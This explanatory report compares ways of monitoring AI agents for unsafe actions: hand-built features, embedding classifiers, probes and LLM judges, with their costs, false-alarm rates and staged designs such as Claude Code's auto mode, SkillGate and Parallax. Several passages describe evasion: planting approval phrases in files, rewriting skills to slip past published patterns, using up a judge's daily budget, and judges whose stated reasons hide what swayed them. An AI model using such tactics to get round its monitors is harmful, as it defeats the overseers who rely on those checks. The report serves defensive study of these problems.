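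Her second argument is that explanations of black boxes can't be fully faithful. If a simpler model imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the simpler model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which cases those are. Even a close imitation may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It found that the linear model depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. The staff directory in the SHAP example has the same problem.

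People may also be unable to tell what an opaque model leaves out. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A readable model would have made the omission visible and so passed the fourth test.

Rudin's point about accuracy applies to agents only if developers can find meaningful features in traces. Embeddings far outperformed structural features in Zavrak's experiment, but this is weak evidence against her point because the structural features left out facts such as who received an email. Rudin also concedes that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, although she had not encountered such a problem.

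Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations as she defines them, where a second model imitates the first, but not to every kind of explanation. An auditor can measure the effect of a specific change exactly. If an auditor replaces Omar's address with Lena's, reruns an embedding classifier and sees the score fall from 0.9 to 0.2, then that change lowers the score by 0.7. The test doesn't show what would happen with a third address.

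Rudin's argument about data-entry errors also counts against long lists of hand-built features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so even if people mistype only 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. Feature code can also produce wrong values, for example when a field is renamed. If each of Sanna's 51 features had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 40% of traces would have at least one wrong value.

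### Whether people notice errors in readable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested whether readable models help people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, every group received the same predictions, so any difference between groups had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

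People who saw the weights of the two-feature model did best on the third test, predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without weights followed theirs, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

A more worrying result for auditors is that people who saw the model's weights corrected one of its large errors less than people who didn't. The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

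Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, they added a text that pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than participants who saw the weights in the first two experiments.

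These participants were laypeople, and unlike an auditor, they couldn't rerun the model or inspect its training data. They were probably more like an employee who reviews dozens of flagged sessions a day. It may help such an employee to see a session's unusual facts and give an opinion before seeing the classifier's score. A list of feature contributions alone may not be enough to reveal an error, though the size of the effect may be different for agent traces than for apartments.

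### Explaining embeddings and probes

An operator can explain an embedding classifier's decision by showing the labelled traces whose embeddings are closest to the new trace's. If the classifier decides by a vote among those neighbours, they are the cause of the decision. Rudin accepts this kind of case-based reasoning as interpretable. If XGBoost makes the decision, the neighbours are only similar traces, and the decision may not depend on what makes them similar.

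For session A, the closest trace might well be session B, which is labelled safe. This would not justify a flag, but it would show the auditor that the embedding barely separates the two recipients. A large distance to every neighbour suggests that the training data contained nothing like the new trace. However, the neighbours may contain other people's emails, which the person contesting the decision may have no right to read.

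Probes can use the sparse autoencoder features described earlier, each of which may correspond to a concept. In *Looking Inside*, Zenity Labs describes what appears to be the detector that Fomin tested, along with a second classifier that uses these features to give reasons. When a made-up prompt used role play to ask for help with a bomb, the active features included one described as detecting requests for dangerous chemicals or explosives. The operator can give such a reason without storing the conversation or sharing it with an outside company.

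If the second classifier is linear, an auditor can calculate each feature's contribution exactly, as with a term in the additive model. The feature's description is less certain, because somebody has to infer it from texts that activate the feature. One feature in the bomb example is described as detecting conversations from a particular chat dataset, which fits Fomin's finding that some of these features are shortcuts for recognising a dataset. Zenity Labs acknowledges that many features activate at once and that some are hard to interpret or unrelated to the topic.

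Another problem is that the reasons come from a different classifier than the decision. Fomin's main probe used layer 31 of the language model, while the autoencoder features came from layer 27, the deepest layer with an available trained autoencoder. The two classifiers can disagree, so Rudin's objection applies in full. An operator could avoid this problem by letting the autoencoder-based classifier make the decisions, if it is accurate enough.

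### Reasons written by LLM judges

An LLM judge can explain its verdict in ordinary language. For session A, it might write that the agent sent internal files to an outside address without permission. An auditor can check that statement against the trace but can't tell by reading either one whether those facts led to the verdict.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant labels to pairs of texts and had a judge choose between the texts. In one test, the labels dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it was dated 2025. They also counted how often the judge's written reason mentioned the label. Each test used 100 pairs.

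| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: label mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Creative writing: label mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The dates changed GPT-4o's verdicts, but none of its reasons mentioned them. Qwen's 57% is harder to interpret because it covers all the verdicts, including those the label didn't change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found that judges' reasons often omit date and authorship labels that affect their verdicts.

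These studies concern writing quality, and the models in the table are no longer current, but traces can also contain misleading labels. An attacker could plant "approved by the security team" in a file. If the phrase changed a judge's verdict but the judge's stated reason didn't mention it, an auditor who read only the reasons would miss the manipulation. Deleting the phrase and rerunning the judge is a better test.

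Changing how judges write their reasons may make their verdicts depend less on who they are told wrote a text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models compare summaries, mostly pairs of paraphrases with the same content. The experimenters first attached false authorship labels to the summaries, then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. They changed only 5% to 22% when they had to write notes quoting the texts, then score only from those notes, which were locked before scoring.

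The improvement is large, although Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. It may be partly because the locked notes led judges to declare most pairs equal, which leaves fewer preferences to overturn. Ties can't explain all of it, because judges using a prompt that only listed the criteria also declared many ties when the labels were hidden, yet still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal. An auditor can also check every quotation in the locked notes against the trace.

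Written reasons can be useful even when incomplete. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, judges generally became less consistent when prompted to give a verdict without an explanation. An operator who drops the reasons because they may be unfaithful could therefore get worse verdicts.

A person still needs to check the reasons even when a second language model has checked them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a legal expert in assessing explanations for classifiers of human rights cases. The expert's assessments were stable, but the models' assessments of the same document often differed. The study used only 30 documents, so the measured agreement between the models and the expert was too uncertain to rely on.

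### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act set duties on logging, transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. The European Union postponed these duties in an amendment known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

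A safety classifier for agents is not automatically high-risk. One that checks an office assistant's emails probably falls outside the high-risk categories, while one built into an agent that screens job applicants may be part of a high-risk system. The Omnibus defines a "safety component" as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. This could cover a classifier that stops an agent from opening the wrong valve in a chemical plant, but it fits one that prevents leaks of sales figures much less well. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

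Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the text). Under Article 13, the organisation that uses the system must be able to interpret its output. The European Commission's *Article 13* summary adds that the instructions should cover accuracy, limitations, oversight measures and logging. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, including by overriding its output and staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The apartment experiments suggest that displaying a model's weights won't by itself prevent this.

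None of these articles requires hand-built features or an interpretable model. The Omnibus lists expert systems, machine learning on structured data or text, generative AI and agentic AI as types of system that assessment bodies may have to examine. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explainability techniques as one way to help meet Article 13, so a provider could use an embedding classifier or an LLM judge and explain its output by other means.

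Article 86 is closer to the fifth test. *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes it as a right to an explanation for people adversely affected by certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant might therefore be entitled to an explanation, but an employee whose email was blocked usually would not be.

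## What each approach costs to run and maintain

The EU AI Act leaves most operators free to use either hand-built features or a pretrained model, so cost can determine their choice. Operators pay for computing each time the classifier checks an action, for labeling its training traces, for engineers to build and maintain it, and for reviewers to examine the sessions it flags. Most published figures cover only computing, which may well be the smallest of these costs.

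### Computing per action

Hand-built features need very little computing. Sanna's detector computes 51 features and runs a random forest in under 1 ms per trace on an Intel i7 without a GPU. Sequeira and Iqbal report under 10 ms per trace for their XGBoost checks, though that figure seems to leave out the time their agent spends writing extra text to state where each argument came from.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that holds each tool call while it compares the arguments with 22 hand-written text patterns and the operator's policies. Across 1,000 calls, the firewall added a median of 8.3 ms, and more than 23.1 ms for the slowest 1%. These times include the round trip to a separate server program in a local deployment, and would be longer with a distant server.

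Logging a call can take longer than checking it. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), checking a call's format and access token took less than 0.02 ms, while writing a log entry safely to disk took 4 to 12 ms.

A small sentence encoder takes tens of milliseconds to process a prompt on a modest GPU. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for harmful prompts that uses an encoder with 33 million parameters. On a Tesla T4, the encoder took 35.3 ms per prompt and logistic regression took another 2.7 ms. The whole pipeline had a median of 40.9 ms, but the slowest 1% of prompts took about 326 ms. The test had only 100 prompts, so the 326 ms figure depends on one or two of them.

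The classifier can take longer than the encoder. In the same test, a random forest with 500 trees added about 132 ms per prompt. This is hard to reconcile with Sanna's figure, because Sanna's forest has 100 trees and would still take about 26 ms if time scales with the number of trees. Sanna may have scored many traces together and divided the total time, which would not show the delay for a single call.

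A probe adds even less time if the model it reads is already running. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters took 26.4 ms to process a short prompt and produce one token, and 29.7 ms with a probe attached. When the guard model Llama Guard 3 ran first, the total rose to 123.2 ms and peak GPU memory rose from 6.5 to 22.8 GB.

The speed of guard models and LLM judges depends heavily on how many tokens they generate. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) generates a single token, allow or block, in a median of 19 to 25 ms. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guards on the same type of GPU. Llama Guard 3 generates about 3 tokens and takes 0.15 seconds per step. The other guard also outputs a reason and sometimes a question for the user, so it generates about 78 tokens and takes 1.57 seconds.

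Commercial judges took 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the slowest, although Anthropic designed it to be lightweight. Its median time was 2.1 seconds in *Parallax* (2026), so operators need to time a judge with the prompt and provider they intend to use.

| Method | Source and date | Typical time | Hardware and coverage |
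|---|---|---|---|
| 51 features, random forest | Sanna, November 2025 | Under 1 ms per trace | Intel i7, no GPU; features and classifier |
| Text patterns and policies | Yuan and colleagues, March 2026 | 8.3 ms per call | Local deployment; includes the server round trip |
| Sentence encoder, logistic regression | Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026 | 41 ms per prompt | Tesla T4; whole pipeline |
| Probe on a running model | *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, January 2026 | 3 ms added per prompt | At most 512 tokens; excludes the model itself |
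| Guard, one token | *Persona Guardrail*, October 2026 | 19–25 ms per call | One accelerator; excludes network and application |
| Guard with reasons | *SAFETY SENTRY*, July 2026 | 1.57 s per step | NVIDIA A40 |
| Judge, 4 billion parameters | *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, March 2026 | About 0.49 s per call | Model run locally |
| Judge, 35 billion parameters | Sequeira and Iqbal, March 2026 | 1.2 s per call | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs |
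| Commercial judges | *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, March 2026 | 1.5–5.9 s per prompt | Provider's hardware |

The software around a model can affect its running time more than the model's size does. A small classifier in *Parallax* took 1.9 seconds, almost as long as the LLM judge, because of start-up overhead in the program that ran it. Models of that kind normally take 10 to 50 ms.

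A guardrail labeled "rule-based" can still be slow. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that act in a simulated physical world. A system that only matched text and states added practically no time per episode. Two other systems, which the paper classes as rule-based, added 7.6 and 22.8 seconds because they use an LLM to apply their rules.

For an agent that takes seconds per step, the difference between 1 ms and 40 ms hardly matters. The agent in *SAFETY SENTRY* took 3.75 seconds per step, so the guard that gives reasons made each step about 42% longer, while Llama Guard 3 added 4%.

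Long traces can change these figures considerably. Suppose a session has 20 steps of 500 tokens each. A judge processes 10,000 tokens if it reads the trace once at the end, but 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 if it rereads everything after each step. Caching the results of computation on earlier steps avoids most of this repetition. Hand-built counts avoid the problem because code can add each new call to a running total.

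### When a probe is cheap

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini. The researchers estimate that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM classifier of similar accuracy. Using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

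Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that a guard model needed about 760,000 times as many additional arithmetic operations as a probe, an even larger ratio. Such ratios overstate the difference in waiting time. In the Llama measurements above, the probe added 3.2 ms and Llama Guard 3 added 96.8 ms, only about 30 times as long.

A probe takes little compute only if a model has already computed the activations it uses. If the agent model's provider doesn't share them, someone has to run the whole trace through another model first, which takes about as much compute as running a guard model of the same size that outputs one token. An operator who already runs a guard model on every trace could attach a probe to that model instead, with little extra compute.

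Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long inputs cost more than ten times as much as training their new probe designs on short ones, with similar results. Agent traces are often long, so the difference in cost could matter more for agents than for chats.

### Labelling

Sanna recommends 200 labelled traces for each agent model, half of them unsafe, with retraining every three months or after a major model update. If a person needs five minutes to label a trace, 200 traces take about 17 hours. But this assumes the operator already has 100 unsafe traces. If 1% of sessions are unsafe, finding 100 by random sampling means reading about 10,000 sessions, which would take about 833 hours at five minutes each.

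Researchers therefore often create unsafe traces artificially, as Sanna did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how scarce real ones can be. In auto mode, an LLM judge approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees but had only 52 real dangerous actions, because the agent had to attempt something dangerous during normal use and somebody had to notice. The judge missed 17% of the 52, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

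Written rules and LLM judges need no labels for training, but developers still need some labelled traces to measure how often they are wrong.

### Upkeep

Hand-built features need new code when tools or harms change, such as when developers add a share_file tool or rename a "recipient" argument. Developers may not notice that a feature is out of date until the classifier misses a leak.

An embedding classifier can process a new tool immediately, but the operator needs fresh labelled traces to check whether its scores still make sense, and may also need to change the threshold. Ahmed and colleagues tested their filter on 60 prompts that hid a harmful request in a harmless-looking template. It caught none of them at the default threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03. They report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, so the lower threshold should cause no false alarms. That claim is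 hard to reconcile with the same classifier's precision of 95.2% at 0.25, which implies that it flagged around 5% of harmless prompts.

The operator also has to keep the encoder fixed. A new version may assign different numbers to the same text, which would make the old classifier's weights meaningless. Replacing the encoder means embedding the stored traces again, retraining the classifier and choosing a new threshold. The embedding is manageable, since a million texts at 35.3 ms each take about 10 hours on one T4, but it requires the operator to have kept the text as well as the vectors.

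An LLM judge replaces some of this code with written instructions, which also need upkeep. Auto mode's default prompt has more than twenty rules on what to block, and users can add a list of the domains and services that count as internal. A company that changes its email domain has to update that list, just as it would have to update the outside-recipient feature.

People may avoid upkeep by writing rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically any command.

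None of these studies reports how many hours people spent on labelling or maintenance, so they can't show which approach takes less work to maintain. The closest figure comes from a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a UK company, attacked auto mode. The judge's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part or how long the changes took.

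### False alarms when unsafe sessions are rare

Sanna gives an example of an operator with 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them unsafe. The classifier has a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. It therefore flags:

- 100 × 0.93 = 93 unsafe sessions;
- 9,900 × 0.071 = about 703 safe sessions.

Precision is 93 / 796, or about 12%. Sanna describes the same classifier as having "92.9% precision", which is correct only when half of all sessions are unsafe, as in the test data. In general, if p is the share of unsafe sessions, r is recall and f is the false positive rate:

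precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If each review takes five minutes, the 796 flags take 66 hours a day, which is full-time work for about eight people. The table shows how the result depends on p.

| Unsafe sessions | Unsafe sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,650 | 355 | 93% | 417 hours |
| 1% | 93 | 703 | 12% | 66 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | 709 | 1.3% | 60 hours |

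When unsafe sessions are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on false alarms, so their workload hardly falls if unsafe sessions become even rarer. If a classifier screens 10,000 sessions a day and catches 93 of the 100 unsafe ones, it can reach a precision of 50% only by flagging at most 93 of the 9,900 safe ones, a false positive rate of 0.94%. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but the classifier would then miss more than 7 unsafe sessions a day.

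Computing takes little time compared with review. Sanna's classifier takes under 1 ms per trace, or less than 10 seconds a day for all 10,000 sessions. Sequeira and Iqbal's judge takes 2.4 seconds per trace if it checks every action that changes something, or about 6.7 hours a day on two GPUs. That is a tenth of the time reviewers would spend on the flags from Sanna's classifier.

A classifier that is cheap to run can cost more overall once people have to review its false alarms. Guan and colleagues tested a probe and a guard model on the same chat responses, setting each threshold to target a 5% false positive rate. On new responses, the probe had a false positive rate of 19.0% and recall of 98.6%, compared with 5.6% and 96.8% for the guard. At those rates, 9,900 safe sessions a day would produce 1,881 false alarms from the probe and 554 from the guard. Using the probe would save a little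 computing but add 111 hours of review a day.

That comparison doesn't count against probes in general. When Guan and colleagues scored responses as the model wrote them, a different probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe responses, compared with 5.8% for the guard. The guard caught slightly more of the harmful responses (94.8% compared with 91.3%).

### Aegis's false alarms

Hand-built checks can also have few false alarms. Aegis flagged 6 of 500 benign tool calls (1.2%). All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which one of its patterns treats as a sign of attack. Because people can read the rules, an operator could fix this by adding an exception for the database tool.

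Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but this result and its false positive rate both have wide margins of error. With 500 calls, the true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 2.6%. A true miss rate of 6% would be compatible with no misses in 48 attacks, even if the attacks were a random sample. They weren't, because Yuan and colleagues based them on documented techniques, and Aegis's patterns target the same categories. Only two of the 48 involved sending data out, as in session A. One of Aegis's patterns matches email addresses as possible leaks of personal data, but it would match both Omar's and Lena's.

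The 1.2% false-alarm rate is also per call. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.988⁵ = 5.9% in a harmless session of five calls and 21% in one of 20 calls. To compare Aegis with Sanna's detector, an operator needs to convert both rates to the same unit.

### Who handles a false alarm

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what happens next. Auto mode's judge blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. With 20 checked calls per session, about 7.7% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false alarm, slightly more than in Sanna's example. Auto mode returns the reason for each block to the agent instead of sending the alarm to a person. The agent then usually finds another way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Letting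 the agent try again works only for classifiers that check an action before it runs, so it would not help with detectors that need the complete trace.

People who review actions may miss the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The experimenters replaced one harmless command per session with the text of a clearly dangerous one. Testers rejected 143 of these dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

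Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects. Nearly all the commands they saw were harmless, whereas about one in nine flagged sessions is unsafe in Sanna's example. If only 0.1% of sessions were unsafe, one in 77 flagged sessions would be, and tired reviewers might dismiss many real incidents along with the false alarms.

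## Systems that combine hand-built features with pretrained models

An operator whose reviewers face too many false alarms can have a second, more careful classifier check whatever the first one flags. If the first is a set of hand-written rules that take little compute and the second is an LLM judge, the judge has to run on only a small share of actions. Developers can also feed hand-built features and embeddings to a single classifier. Or they can have a language model write the features or fill in their values, and leave the decision to a simple classifier.

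### Costs and error rates of two stages

Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage per action, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of actions that the first stage passes on. The average cost per action is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

At an illustrative price of $0.002 per call to a judge, judging a million actions costs $2,000. If rules send only 5% of those actions to the judge, judging costs $100, plus the cost of running the rules.

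The share passed on depends on the first stage's recall r₁, its false positive rate f₁ and the share p of actions that are unsafe:

e = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁

With p = 1%, r₁ = 0.98 and f₁ = 4%, e is 0.0098 + 0.0396, or about 5%. About four-fifths of the actions sent to the judge are safe. If unsafe actions are even rarer, e is almost equal to f₁, so the rules' false alarms largely determine the cost of running the judge.

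If the system blocks an action only when both stages flag it, then

recall = r₁ × r₂ and false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

where r₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the actions it receives. With r₂ = 0.90 and f₂ = 5%, recall is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88 and the false positive rate is 0.2%. Out of a million actions, 10,000 of them unsafe, the system blocks 8,820 unsafe actions and 1,980 safe ones. The rules alone would have blocked 9,800 and 39,600. The judge never sees the 200 unsafe actions that the rules miss, so improving the judge can't help with those.

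If either stage may block an action, recall is at least that of the better stage. The false positive rate is at most the sum of the two stages' rates, each measured over all actions, and equals that sum when the stages never raise a false alarm on the same action. This arrangement saves little money because the second stage must check every action the first did not block, about 95% of actions in this example.

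### Text patterns before a judge

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) screens agent skills with 530 text patterns followed by an LLM judge. The patterns look for signs of attack, such as the path to a file of stored credentials. By default, a skill that matches no pattern counts as safe. If a skill does match, then instead of the whole file, the judge (GPT-5.4 mini) reads up to 20 passages, each extending 500 characters to either side of a match.

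The test set has 150 hand-written malicious skills and 1,500 real benign ones. Results with a judge are averages of three runs.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Judge reads every file in full | 80.4% | 1.76% | 1,650 |
| Patterns, then judge | 76.9% | 1.13% | 540 |

The staged version used 76.9% fewer tokens than the judge that read everything. It sent 32.7% of the files to the judge, with an average of about 1,300 tokens per file instead of about 1,800, so both the number of calls and c₂ fell. Screening took 139 ms for a file with no match and 2.2 seconds for one that went to the judge, with an average of 818 ms.

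The patterns saved money but did not clearly improve accuracy. F1 was 0.817 with them and 0.813 without. The lower false positive rate may be due to chance, since the staged version raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms in its three runs.

The judge caught 0.769 / 0.900 = 85% of the malicious files it received. Multiplying the patterns' recall of 90.0% by the judge's recall of 80.4% on all files would have predicted a combined recall of 72%, below the actual 76.9%. One plausible reason is that some files are hard for both stages, such as those that hide commands in invisible characters. Another is that the judge read passages in one version and whole files in the other. r₂ has to be measured in a test of the whole system, because the second stage's recall when tested alone can be misleading.

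About 9% of the test files are malicious, but Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% of skills as malicious in the marketplace collection described earlier. At that rate, SkillGate's precision in a real marketplace would fall from 87.5% to about 10%, although the true share of malicious skills is probably higher. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has not seen the patterns, yet they have published all 530. An attacker could rewrite a skill until it matches none of them, and the skill would never reach the judge. Sending the judge a random sample of unmatched files would catch a few of these and show how often the patterns miss malicious skills.

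The connection between stages can matter more than the choice of judge. Yang and colleagues also tested Cisco's scanner with the same judge model reading every file, and the scanner caught only 18.0% of malicious skills. They attribute this low rate to how the scanner ties the judge's verdict to the severity of its rule matches.

*SkillSieve* (2026) describes a system with more stages. Static checks, including about 60 text rules, clear about 86% of skills without an LLM call. Four LLM tasks then examine different aspects of each remaining skill, and several LLMs vote on the high-risk cases.

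### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic puts fixed rules before the judge in auto mode. The rules let the agent read and search files. They also let it edit files inside the project, because users can review and undo those edits through version control. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the judge.

The judge has two stages, both of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described them. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, the model evaluates the same input again and reasons before it answers. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation on the prompt, and the added computation is mostly for the reasoning.

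| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tool calls blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had caught (1 − 0.83 / 0.934 ≈ 0.11). The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is presumably an average over several runs, because no whole number out of 52 gives that percentage.

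In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated that as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

The judge doesn't check actions that a rule already allows. In auto mode, Anthropic therefore suspends users' own rules if they would allow practically any command, because such rules would let the most dangerous commands run without the judge checking them.

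People also chose the judge's input, which includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions planted in a file don't reach the judge directly. Adding the explanations and results made the judge worse at catching dangerous actions. When it received only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design is a disadvantage in cases like session A, where the judge could see Omar's address in the email but not whether it came from one of the files.

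### When either stage may block

*Parallax* has four tiers: written policy rules, two automatic classifiers, an LLM judge and a person. One classifier is a set of 37 text patterns, and the other is DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model fine-tuned to detect planted instructions. Either can block an action. The evaluation sent 280 harmful tool calls and 50 legitimate ones directly to these tiers, without running the agent.

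With DeBERTa checking every type of action, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate calls (36%). DeBERTa caused 14 of these false alarms (28% of legitimate calls), the judge caused 4 (8%) and the patterns caused none. DeBERTa had been trained on prompts rather than tool calls, and it labelled ordinary emails and file contents as attacks with a confidence of 1.00.

The default configuration skips DeBERTa for seven types of action, including sending email, and passes them to the judge instead. It blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate calls, though zero errors in 50 calls is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%. The recall figure is optimistic because the developer, Joel Fokou, added policy rules and 17 more text patterns to close gaps found in early tests, and the paper doesn't test the finished rules on a separate set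 of attacks.

By default, the judge in *Parallax* makes at most 100 evaluations a day. For an operator with 10,000 actions a day, it could evaluate only 1% of them, and the system would have to rely on its first two tiers for the rest. An attacker could deliberately use up the day's evaluations. The judge receives only the proposed action and its contents, so a planted conversation can't influence it, but it also can't check whether the user asked for the email to Omar.

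In Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry, the first stage can allow an action, block it or pass it on, so later stages can't correct an action it wrongly allows or blocks. The system then allows an undecided action if its sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources, and sends the rest to an LLM judge. The XGBoost version sent 3.1% of actions to the judge, and the version with hand-written rules sent 31.0%. At 1.2 seconds per judgement, the judge adds an average of 37 ms per action with XGBoost and 372 ms with the rules. A more accurate first stage can therefore reduce the total delay even if it is slower than a set of rules.

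### One classifier for both kinds of input

A joint model appends hand-built features to the embedding. If the pooled embedding has 1,536 numbers, adding a flag for outside recipients makes 1,537, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each. It can use the flag to identify outside recipients and the embedding for information that the hand-built features don't cover.

A single useful column among so many can have less influence than it should. A random forest typically considers only about the square root of the number of columns at each split. With 1,537 columns that is 39, so the flag has a 2.5% chance of being considered at a given split. XGBoost avoids this problem because it considers every column by default. In a linear classifier with the ridge penalty from the earlier example, a separate flag with little variation (λ = 1) keeps only 9% of its unpenalised weight. Multiplying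 the flag by 10 before training raises λ to 100, so the flag keeps 91%.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) combines the two kinds of input at every step of a trace. A frozen sentence encoder embeds the step's text, and four hand-built features describe whether its action targets somebody outside the user's known contacts. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the whole sequence and predicts whether an attacker hijacked the agent, where the attack entered, and which steps it affected. For sessions A and B, the features would supply the information missing from the embedding if Lena is in the contact list and Omar is not.

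On tasks missing from the training data, DriftNet had an F1 of 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 traces in which the agent saw a planted instruction but resisted it, so it does more than detect that an attack is present. It made 26 errors, 12 of them misses. In nine of the misses, the step marked as the source of the attack contained no readable instruction, which suggests that faulty data caused these misses rather than a weak detector.

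Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared DriftNet with a simple classifier from their dataset paper, *AgentDrift* (2026). That classifier uses six surface features of the whole trace, such as the number of steps, whether it contains an outside web address, and the number of suspicious keywords. On the dataset's original split, it caught 88.0% of attacks in which the agent kept serving the attacker to the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent soon returned to the user's task. On the stricter split by task, the retrained classifier caught 11.1% of these brief hijacks, while DriftNet caught 98.6%. For attacks that took effect after a delay, the retrained classifier caught 17.1% and DriftNet caught 93.2%.

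The comparison shows that surface counts are not enough, but it doesn't measure what the four recipient features contribute. DriftNet also has text embeddings and processes the steps in order, and either could account for much of the gain. Isolating the effect of the recipient features would require training the same network with and without them.

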